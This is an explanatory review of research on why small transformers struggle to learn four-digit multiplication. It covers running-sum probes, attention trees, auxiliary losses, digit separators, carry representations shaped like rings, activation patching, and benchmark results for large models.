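| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry-in | Running sum | Answer digit | Products that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 6 |
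| Thousands | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 10 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 13 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 16 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The units digit depends on a single product of two digits. The thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 products, which involve all eight digits of the question. Changing the last digit of one number can therefore change digits much further left in the answer. For example, raising the last digit of 8331 by one gives 8332 × 5015 = 41,784,980. The running sum in the thousands column rises from 49 to 54, so the carry out of that column rises from 4 to 5 and the ten-thousands digit changes from 7 to 8.

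The leading digits depend on even more products, but they are easier because a rough estimate of the full product is usually enough to determine them. For example, 8,300 × 5,000 is 41.5 million, which gives the 4 and the 1. To find the ten-thousands digit by estimating, a model would usually need to be accurate to a few thousand, or about one part in ten thousand. Here the estimate would have to be within 35, because the product is so close to 41,780,000.

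Bai and colleagues write all numbers units first, so the model gives the answer as 5, 6, 9, 9, 7, 7, 1, 4. For addition, this order removes most of the difficulty, because the digit just written shows whether a carry came into its column. In multiplication, it shows only the last digit of that carry. Suppose the model has written the 9 in the thousands and has computed that the digit products in that column add up to 48. The carry into the thousands must then end in 1. But with four-digit numbers this carry can be as large as 26, so it could be 1, 11 or 21, and the carry into the ten thousands could be 4, 5 or 6. To choose between them, the model also needs at least a rough estimate of the lower columns' total.

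### Training with steps that disappear

Implicit chain of thought goes back to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), in which it raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%. Bai and colleagues use the simpler version that Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced. The model first learns to write the rows of long multiplication and their totals before the answer. For 8331 × 5015, the steps are:

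- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, which makes a total of 124,965
- 8331 × 0 = 0, which leaves the total at 124,965
- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000

With every digit, bracket and plus sign as a token, this takes 46 tokens. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the tokens of the steps. Once training has removed the first $s$ of them, it minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m\mid x),$$

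which is low when the model gives a high probability to the remaining steps and the answer. Bai and colleagues remove eight more tokens after every pass through the training data. After the first removal, the model no longer writes 41,655, but it must still write the total 124,965, which includes that row. It therefore has to get the missing row from its own activations. After six removals no steps are left.

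Each removal changes the task abruptly, which made training unstable for Deng and colleagues. They found it helped to reset the optimiser's stored statistics at every removal and to remove a few more tokens than scheduled about 2% of the time. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning worked less well, as did removing 16 tokens per pass.

The smallest network Bai and colleagues got this to work in has two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 questions, and after 13 passes it answered all 1,000 test questions correctly. The same network, trained on the same questions with only the answers, got about 1% right and hadn't improved after 60 passes. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also got 1%.

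The ordinary model still wrote 81% of the individual digits correctly. During training it learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then the hundreds, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions. If it always gets the learned digits right, it must get the other four right about 62% of the time on average. That is far better than guessing, probably in part because the model estimates the size of the product, but it almost never gets all four right in the same answer.

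### Looking for the running sum in both networks

Bai and colleagues first tested which digits of the question each model uses. They replaced one digit at random, for example changing 8331 to 8332, and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 questions for every combination of question digit and answer digit. In the implicit chain-of-thought model, every digit affected the answer digits it should. In the ordinary model, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the lower digits of the two numbers, so it would tend to miss a carry like the one that changes 7 into 8.

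They then trained linear probes for the running sum. For each answer digit $k$, the probe is a single vector $w_k$ that they fitted so that

$$w_k\cdot h_k\approx\hat c_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the residual stream in the second layer when the model is about to write that digit, after the attention heads and before the MLP. In the example, the probe for the thousands should return 49. Bai and colleagues plotted the mean absolute error for the columns from the hundreds to the millions, and it was much lower in the implicit chain-of-thought model than in the ordinary one.

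The comparison between the models matters more than a probe's ability to estimate the running sum. A linear probe given only the digits of the question could already make a rough estimate, because large digits tend to give large products. On random digits, that estimate would be off by about 13 on average for the running sum in the thousands place. The ordinary model has access to the same digits, so the other model's lower error must come from something it learned to compute in training.

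The written steps did not supply the running sums directly, either. They contain row totals, such as 124,965, whereas 49 and 27 are column totals. The network was never trained to write the running sums, but its activations contain them, at least approximately. The probe doesn't show that the model uses them, and Bai and colleagues did not intervene on the probed direction to see whether the answer would change.

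### Storing digit pairs and fetching them later

The thousands digit needs four products from its own column and information about six more. With two layers of four heads, the network can't fetch them all separately when it writes the digit. Bai and colleagues found that it spreads the work over earlier tokens. From the second number onwards, each first-layer head attends to one digit of each number, or two heads attend to one digit each, so the position receives a pair of digits. The second layer later reads from the positions that store the pairs it needs.

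They describe this in detail for the hundreds digit. In the notation used earlier, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers counted from the right, and $c_k$ are the answer digits. Before the model writes $c_2$, two second-layer heads attend to several earlier positions, including these three:

| Position | Pairs the first layer fetched there | Products in 8331 × 5015 |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2,b_0$ | 3×5 = 15 |
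| $b_2$ | $a_1,b_1$ and $a_0,b_2$ | 3×1 = 3 and 1×0 = 0 |
| $c_0$ | $a_1,b_0$ and $a_0,b_1$ | 3×5 = 15 and 1×1 = 1 |

The first two rows give the column sum of the hundreds, 18. The last row gives the 16 in the tens, which carries 1, so the running sum is 19 and the model writes a 9. Bai and colleagues are unsure how the model gets the remaining product, $a_0b_0$, which has little influence on this digit. They call the pattern an attention tree and say one can be reconstructed for each of the eight answer digits.

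The attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 test questions, show which positions the model reads from, but not what it does with the information. Activation patching could test whether the pair at $b_0$ supplies the product 15. If it does, replacing the activation there with one from a question where the same pair is 4 and 5 should raise the running sum of the hundreds by 5.

### Pairs as sums of vectors

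An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. If it spends a share $\alpha$ of its attention on $a_i$ and the rest on $b_j$, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it would output if it attended to only one of the two digits. The ten possible values of each digit give 100 possible outputs. Mathematicians call such a set a Minkowski sum, meaning all the points one gets by adding a member of one set to a member of another.

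Since the same weights produce both vectors, the points form a nested pattern. With $\alpha=0.8$, for example, there would be ten clusters, one for each value of $a_i$, and inside each cluster the ten values of $b_j$ would repeat the same arrangement at a quarter of the size. Bai and colleagues found such patterns when they projected the heads' outputs into three dimensions.

The sum identifies the pair of digits but is not yet their product. A head that attends to an 8 and a 5 outputs a point that represents "8 and 5", and a nonlinear step, presumably in an MLP, has to turn this into 40. With only 100 possible pairs, that step could be a small multiplication table. Bai and colleagues do not trace this step. They write that the first layer stores partial products, but their evidence mainly shows that it stores the information needed to compute them.

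### Ten digits on a prism

Bai and colleagues also looked at how the two networks represent the digit they are about to write. In the last layer of the implicit chain-of-thought model, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at corresponding corners. The even digits go round their pentagon in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6.

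This shape combines Fourier features of period 2 and 5, like those in pretrained models that add. To measure how well such waves describe the network, Bai and colleagues fitted the six functions

$$\Bigl[\,1,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ (-1)^n\Bigr]$$

to sets of ten values, one value for each digit $n$. The median $R^2$ was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the last layer's activations. Six functions fit any ten numbers fairly well, and for random numbers the average $R^2$ would be 0.56. So 0.99 is strong evidence of periodic structure and 0.84 is weaker evidence. (They also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining waves, but that fit is guaranteed, because the full set can reproduce any ten numbers.)

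The ordinary model showed no such pattern at the hundreds digit, even though it eventually learned to predict that digit, so the prism seems unnecessary for getting a digit right. The prism also describes only the format of the answer, so we can't learn from it how the model multiplies.

Some errors of pretrained models suggest that they also track parity separately. *Close enough?* tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications with up to three digits in one number and four in the other. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right digit, compared with the 44.4% expected if the wrong digits were random. On a prism like the one above, such errors would stay on the correct pentagon. The share was only about 70% in two other Qwen models, and the effect was absent from small Llama and Gemma models, whose accuracy was much lower. Nobody has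 looked for the prism inside Qwen3.5-2B.

The same study also tested the carry-potential formula that Wen and colleagues had fitted to addition errors. The formula described the errors in two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line would, with an $R^2$ of −1.74. The carry potential also has a much wider range in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99 but staying below 3 when three numbers are added.

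### Adding the running sum to the training loss

If the ordinary model fails because it never learns to combine the distant digits, then training it to predict the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues added a linear map to the output of two attention heads in the second layer. At each answer position $k$, the map on head $h$ makes a prediction $z_k^h$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\bigl(z_k^h-\hat c_k\bigr)^2 .$$

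The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. For 8331 × 5015, the targets for the second term are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The network never sees written steps. With the second term, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. Like the ordinary model, it learned the outer digits first, but it then learned the middle ones too, ending with the hundred-thousands digit.

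Two layers are enough, since accuracy rose from 1% to 99% with the same architecture. The network had failed because the ordinary loss didn't lead it to a solution. In ordinary training, the loss on the middle digits stops falling even though they are the only digits still producing errors to learn from. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to its weights lowers the loss.

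It is less clear why the added loss helps. The network could have lacked this particular variable, or the running sum could give a more gradual signal. If the model's estimate for the thousands is 47 instead of 49, the added loss is small, and if it is 20, the added loss is large. The ordinary loss has the digit 9 as its target and treats an 8 as wrong just as it does a 2. Training the same heads to predict another quantity, such as the column sum without the carry, would help to separate the two explanations, but Bai and colleagues report no such comparison.

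Supplying the running sum therefore makes the task learnable for this network, but this doesn't prove that every successful model uses it. The model trained with the added loss has an attention tree similar to that of the implicit chain-of-thought model, but one of its second-layer heads attends to all the necessary digits at once. The loss ensures only that the two heads produce the running sum, not that the answer depends on it. To test that, one could insert the output of these heads at the ten thousands in 8332 × 5015 into 8331 × 5015. If the answer depends on the running sum, changing the sum from 27 to 28 should change the digit from 7 to 8.

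### Can't transformers learn multiplication?

The title *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* is broader than the paper's experiments support, since two of its networks learned to multiply four-digit numbers. The experiments show that a particular training method failed, and results from other groups show how much that failure depends on the data and the size of the model.

Bai and colleagues support the general claim with a model of 2 billion parameters, which they say still levels off at 95% after fine-tuning. This is MathGLM-2B, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, presented as evidence that language models can do arithmetic with "almost 100% accuracy". On their full test, which mixes several kinds of arithmetic, Yang and colleagues give 93%. The figure of 95% for four-digit multiplication appears in a comparison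 by Deng and colleagues, where none of the models writes out steps:

| Model | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), ordinary training | 29% | 1% |
| MathGLM, 100 million | 80% | 56% |
| MathGLM, 500 million | 90% | 60% |
| MathGLM, 2 billion | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small, implicit chain of thought | 100% | 95% |

Accuracy doesn't appear to plateau in these results. MathGLM's error rate on four-digit numbers falls from 20% to 10% to 5% as the model grows. GPT-2 Small reaches 29% accuracy with ordinary training, far more than the model of Bai and colleagues, though both have 12 layers. GPT-2 Small had first learned from ordinary text, and Deng and colleagues trained it on 808,000 questions, ten times as many as Bai's model had. MathGLM had about 50 million records, according to Marcus in *Math is hard*, a critical commentary on the paper.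 Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from MathGLM's results, because a nearly correct answer in multiplication is still wrong. By that standard 95% accuracy is a failure, though it is very different from 1%.

A model can also reach nearly perfect accuracy without written steps or an added loss. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on five-digit multiplication. A one-layer model got 0%. They then tried writing the answer from the units digit up, adding layers, and including more easy questions, in which the second number has only one nonzero digit.

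| Changes to the one-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Units first | 0% |
| More easy questions | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, units first | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy questions | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Once the model is deep enough, the easy questions in the training data make the largest difference. Each is a single row of long multiplication, such as 8331 × 10, so they teach the model the same rows that implicit chain of thought makes it write. A suitable mix of questions therefore still helps the model learn. Qiu and colleagues found that too many easy questions lower accuracy, because the model sees too few difficult ones.

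Depth matters less when the model writes the units digit first. With four layers, the units-first model reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 7.5% for the model that starts with the leading digit. With 12 layers, the figures were 99.9% and 79.1%. These results must include the easy questions, since without them the 12-layer units-first model got only 8.7%.

Qiu and colleagues also showed that a one-layer model could multiply and carry within a row of long multiplication but couldn't add several rows. When the second number had only one nonzero digit, the model that writes the leading digit first got 85.3% of the answers right. They then let the first and last digits of the second number vary and kept the three between them at zero, so that the two rows overlapped in only two places of the answer, the ten thousands and the hundred thousands. The model got these digits right 29% and 40% of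 the time, and every other digit at least 85% of the time. When all the digits could vary, its accuracy from the hundreds to the ten millions was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Even within a row, the leading-digit-first model failed when a carry had to travel beyond the three neighbouring digits that its three heads read, as in 47134 × 9 = 424,206. Quirke and Barez found the same weakness in addition. In the units-first model, one head read the answer digits already written, which helped with long carries. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also reports that transformers learn the answer digits of such products semi-independently.

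The failure does seem robust for networks trained from scratch on four-digit questions and answers alone. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model on a million examples in the usual digit format. It reached 1% accuracy and the middle digits never converged, though this was the only model they trained in that format.

### What current models can multiply

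Older figures for large models support the title better than newer ones. GPT-4 got 6 of 100 four-digit products right when Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested it, and 4% when Deng and colleagues (2024) made it answer directly. In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda reported in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* how 13 newer models did on 1,000 four-digit questions without written steps. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%.

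Baherwani and colleagues point out that these results are not a ranking, because they reached the models through outside providers and couldn't control how the providers ran them. Bai and colleagues suspected that commercial models that multiply correctly might be using tools. Tool use is unlikely to explain the score of Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are public, because it still got 90.6% when served locally.

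Some large transformers have learned four-digit multiplication almost completely, but small models do much worse. *Close enough?*, published in October 2026, found that Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of all the questions right and 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Nobody has shown how the large models do it. They could be using running sums, heuristics or something else, and the methods of Bai and colleagues have so far been applied only to two-layer networks.

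### Does the distance lie in the problem or in the layout?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that an answer digit depends on question digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring cells.

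To demonstrate this, Wei wrote two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the product $a_ib_j$, with extra rows below for the carries. Products for the same digit of the answer lie on the same diagonal. In every step, each value moves one cell along its diagonal towards the first column. The cells in the first column keep the remainder after division by 2 and pass the rest to the next row as a carry. After enough steps, the first column contains the answer. For 5 × 7 = 35, this takes six steps.

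Wei trained a neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters to carry out a single step. This kind of network applies one rule to every cell and its eight neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits each. No transformer described above generalises nearly this far.

The comparison with transformers is uneven, however. The grid already contains all the digit products, so the automaton only has to learn to add and carry. Training also supplies the correct next state of the grid at every step, which gives the automaton more guidance than the running sums that Bai and colleagues added to their loss. The automaton repeats its rule about as many times as the numbers have bits, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers for each token.

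Wei also gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers with 6,625 parameters each. They predicted single steps perfectly in training but failed on larger grids, where they had to apply the step repeatedly to their own output. So the layout alone does not solve the problem. Wei argues that the layout and the architecture form a single whole, and that a transformer doesn't suit the grid.

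Wei's argument shows that the distance between the digits depends on how they are arranged. The dependence remains in any arrangement, since the ten-thousands digit of 8331 × 5015 changes when the 1 becomes a 2. In Wei's grid, this information travels one cell at a time over many steps, which he doesn't count as long-range dependency. He tested only binary numbers. In decimal, a cell could hold any product from 0 to 81, and he expects this to need a more elaborate encoding, though still a local one.

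The network that Bai and colleagues analyzed fits part of this argument. Its first layer stores digit pairs at separate positions, and its second layer collects the pairs that belong to the same column, much as values collect along the diagonals of Wei's grid. The network thus builds a version of the grid from numbers written in a line. But it uses connections it learned for four-digit numbers, and there is no evidence that it could multiply longer ones.

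## Carries arranged on a ring in a second multiplication transformer

Bai and colleagues raised a small transformer's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from about 1% to 99% by adding the running sum to its training loss. In October 2026, Satariyan and colleagues reported that changing the format can produce much of the same gain. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products, without written steps. When they put a space between the digits, the share of completely correct answers rose from 1% to 89%. They then looked for the carry inside the network and tried to swap it for a different one, which Bai and colleagues had not done with the running sum.

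### What the spaces change

The number 8331 is four tokens without spaces and seven with a space between digits, because each space is a token. The spaces are the same in every question, so they contain no information about the product.

The 89% is the best of three training runs from different random weights. The other two reached 80% and 78%, so a typical model gets nearly one product in five wrong. Satariyan and colleagues trained the format without spaces only once, but Bai and colleagues saw similar failures, so bad luck probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Memorisation can't explain the success, since the million training questions cover only about 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

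Qiu and colleagues' model learned the task on five-digit numbers without spaces, so Satariyan and colleagues' description of the format as "decisive" applies only to their own set-up.

Their network learned the answer digits in the order in which carries build up, with the middle digits last. Qiu and colleagues had seen a related order when they trained a one-layer network to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. The loss fell first for columns without a carry, then for columns that only produce one, then for columns that only receive one, and last for columns that do both. A network that computes carries would plausibly learn in this order, because it can't use a carry before it can compute it. But the learning order is weak evidence of carrying in the larger task, since the middle digits depend on most of the question and would be hard to learn by any method.

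### Three explanations for the spaces

A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that predicts an answer digit usually holds another answer digit. Its vector initially represents that digit, and later positions may need to read the digit from it. With spaces, the model predicts each answer digit from the space before it, which it uses only for that prediction. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the prediction slot. They guess that the network learns to carry because each answer digit has its own dedicated slot.

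They have not tested this guess, and they name two alternatives. One is that the spaces help simply because they give the network more positions to compute in. London and Kanade (2025) studied this effect in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Pause tokens are filler symbols, such as dots, that add no information to the input. The paper proves that they enlarge the set of functions that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and low-precision arithmetic can compute. In the proof's construction, the filler positions stand for the gates and wires of a logic circuit, which gives the network room for more intermediate results in parallel. London and Kanade also found that two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones when given pause tokens, and apparently could not learn it without them.

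The theorem concerns inputs and filler that grow longer together, so it doesn't settle whether a dozen or so spaces matter in a problem of fixed size. But the idea suits multiplication, because the network that Bai and colleagues analysed stored pairs of digits at separate positions and collected them later. Spaces would give such a network more places to store them.

The other alternative is that spaces help the network line up the columns. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, showed how much alignment can matter. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits and tested it without written steps. These are the results for two four-digit numbers:

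| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 8% |
| Zeros added so that all numbers have the same length | 73% |
| Product written units first | 28% |
| Both changes | 100% |

Shen and colleagues also put a space before each digit, but only so that the model would read each digit as a separate token. The space is part of the digit's token and creates no extra position, so these gains don't come from free slots. The zeros help because they let the model apply one rule to short and long numbers. Satariyan and colleagues trained only on pairs of four-digit numbers, which are already the same length, so this kind of alignment probably explains less of their result.

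To find out which explanation is right, Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer, using a different filler token, and training several models per format with the same amount of compute. It would also be useful to test a format with all the filler between the equals sign and the answer. The network would have just as many extra positions, but none between the answer digits.

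### The carry as an angle

The vectors at the prediction slots form a ring in the residual stream, which the paper compares to a dial. A vector's position around the ring tracks the carry into that slot's column. The ring covers carries from 0 to 30. Larger carries, up to 35 in 9999 × 9999, are possible but very rare.

Examples with more carries fill more of the ring. Satariyan and colleagues explain that the network uses the same code for all examples, but groups with more carries contain a wider range of carry values. In 1111 × 1111 = 1,234,321, no column produces a carry, so every carry-in is 0 and all the slots belong at the same point on the ring. A group of examples with few carries contains only a few small values, so its vectors cover an arc, while a group with many carries covers more of the ring.

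They explain the differences between columns in the same way. The rings are clearest in the thousands column and above, while the three lowest columns form arcs or partial shapes.

| Column | Largest possible carry-in | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 | arc or partial |
| Tens | 8 | arc or partial |
| Hundreds | 17 | arc or partial |
| Thousands | 26 | ring |
| Ten thousands | 35 | ring |
| Hundred thousands | 27 | ring |
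| Millions | 18 | ring |
| Ten millions | 9 | ring |

The explanation fits most columns, but the hundreds and the ten millions are a problem for it. The carry into the hundreds can take 18 values and forms only a partial shape, whereas the carry into the ten millions can take ten values and forms a ring. But the ten millions column has no digit products of its own, so its carry-in is the answer digit itself, and the ring there may represent digits rather than carries.

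In the last layer, the vectors regroup by the digit the model is about to write. For example, the products 8391 × 5015 = 42,080,865 and 8392 × 5015 = 42,085,880 both have a carry of 2 into the thousands, but their thousands digits are 0 and 5. Their vectors should therefore lie close together on the ring in the middle layers and apart in the last layer. The regrouping is expected, as it was in Qwen3-4B, and the earlier arrangement by carry is more informative. Each drawing shows only one trained model, so it is unclear how much the rings vary between runs.

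### Replacing one carry with another

The ring shows that the slots contain information about the carry. To test whether the network uses it, Satariyan and colleagues patched activations between pairs of products that have the same column sum but different carries. Such a pair is easy to construct for the thousands column by changing one digit:

| Product | Role | Column sum | Carry-in | Running sum | Thousands digit |
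|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8331 × 5015 | target | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 8391 × 5015 | source | 48 | 2 | 50 | 0 |

The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the source and save the vector at the slot before the thousands digit, after a certain layer.
2. Run the network on the target and replace the vector at the same slot and layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the digit.
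4. Count a success if the digit is the one that the target's column sum and the source's carry give together, here (48 + 2) mod 10 = 0.

In general, if the target's carry is larger than the source's by $\Delta$ and the target's digit is $d$, the patched digit should be

$$(d-\Delta)\bmod 10 .$$

Matching the column sums makes the result easier to interpret, because the difference between the two digits then comes only from the carry. A patch that merely disturbed the network and produced a random digit would succeed about one time in ten.

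For the thousands column, the best model's success rate rose through the layers to 0.46, then 0.67, then 0.84 after the fifth of the six layers (block 4 in the paper, which counts from 0). Changing the state at this position alone is thus enough to change the digit as intended in most cases, well above chance.

A patch after the sixth layer doesn't show how the network computes the digit. The sixth layer is the last, so the output stage reads the digit directly from the inserted vector, and the network writes the source's digit whatever method produced it. Satariyan and colleagues include this patch only to check that the procedure works, and base their claim on the earlier layers.

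Even at layers before the last, a successful patch doesn't show where the network computes the carry. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains, an activation saved from one layer already reflects everything the earlier layers did on the source. The vector from the fifth layer may therefore contain a carry computed much earlier and at another position.

### A carry that passes through a neighbouring slot

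In the ten thousands, patches first take effect at the slot of a neighbouring answer digit and only in later layers at the column's own slot. The network therefore seems to assemble the carry at the neighbouring slot and then relay it, as Satariyan and colleagues conclude. They report the same for the hundred thousands.

Such a relay would save computation, because the running sum of the thousands already determines the carry into the ten thousands. But Satariyan and colleagues have so far only inferred the relay from the places where patches work, and have not identified the attention heads that would move the information. Path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, could test the connection directly.

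From the ten thousands to the millions, patching a column's own slot transfers the source's carry only in some cases, although the ring shows that the carry is there. Patching one slot tests whether that slot alone is enough to change the digit, so a carry held in several places can look weak at each. After the patch, the neighbouring slot still contains the target's carry, which the remaining layers can read. Patching both slots together would show whether this explains the partial transfer. If the success rate stayed low, the network would have to be getting some of the carry from elsewhere.

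The evidence that the network uses the carry is therefore strongest for one column of one model. The carry is clearly present for the other middle columns, but its effect on the answer is only partly established.

### Carry or running sum?

Satariyan and colleagues admit that matched pairs can't distinguish transferring the carry from transferring the running sum, because the column sums are equal and both transfers have the same effect. In the example, the slot could hold the carry 2, which the later layers add to the target's 48, or the finished 50, which they only need to reduce to 0. It could even hold the answer digit 0 already, since the digit that counts as a success is also the source's own digit. The ring is evidence against this last possibility, because the vectors don't group by digit until the last layer, but the patches alone can't rule it out.

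The authors' remedy is to use pairs whose column sums have different last digits. With 8392 × 5015 as the source, the column sum is 53, the carry is 2 and the running sum is 55. If this source's vector replaces the one in 8331 × 5015, the possible results differ:

| What the patch transfers | Thousands digit after the patch |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9 |
| the carry alone, added to the target's 48 | 0 |
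| the running sum or the finished digit | 5 |

A 0 would be strong evidence that the slot holds a separate carry. A 5 would be harder to interpret. The patch replaces the whole vector, so if the slot held both the column sum and a separate carry, the patch would transfer both and the digit would also be 5. Replacing only the part of the vector in the plane of the ring would avoid this problem.

Neither kind of pair can show whether the network holds the whole carry, because only the carry's last digit affects the digit in a column. To test for the full carry, one would have to use pairs whose carries differ by 10 and look for a change in the next digit.

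Satariyan and colleagues write that their findings "complement, rather than contradict" the bag of heuristics, because pretrained language models never trained on a format that gives the carry its own slot. The format may explain part of the difference between the findings, but it can't explain all of it, since the small adders that Quirke and colleagues studied resolve carries without spaces between the digits. Unlike language models, those adders trained only on arithmetic, which could matter as much as the format.

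### Why the mistakes are off by one

When the network gets a digit wrong, the digit is almost always one too high or too low. Satariyan and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may have used a carry that is off by one, which is how Wen and colleagues interpret similar errors in Qwen3-4B's addition. Or it may have the right carry but make a small error in the circular code for the digit, so that the output stage reads the neighbouring digit.

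Both readings can predict the same mistake. In 8331 × 5015, the three lowest columns contribute 5 + 160 + 1,800 = 1,965, so the carry into the thousands is 1, but the total is only 35 short of making it 2. A network that slightly overestimated this total would use a carry of 2 and write 0 instead of 9 in the thousands place. A network with the right carry could also write 0, because 9 and 0 are neighbours when the digits are arranged in order on a circle.

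The distribution of the errors could show whether the carry or the digit code is at fault. Mistakes should cluster where the lower columns come close to the next carry if the carry is at fault, as they do in Qwen3-4B's addition, but the distance to the next carry should make little difference if the digit code is. Another test is to patch questions that the model gets wrong by inserting, at the layer where the ring is clearest, a vector from a correctly answered question with the same column sum and the same carry. The patch should correct the digit if the carry was wrong, but help much less if the error arises later, when the network turns the carry into a digit.
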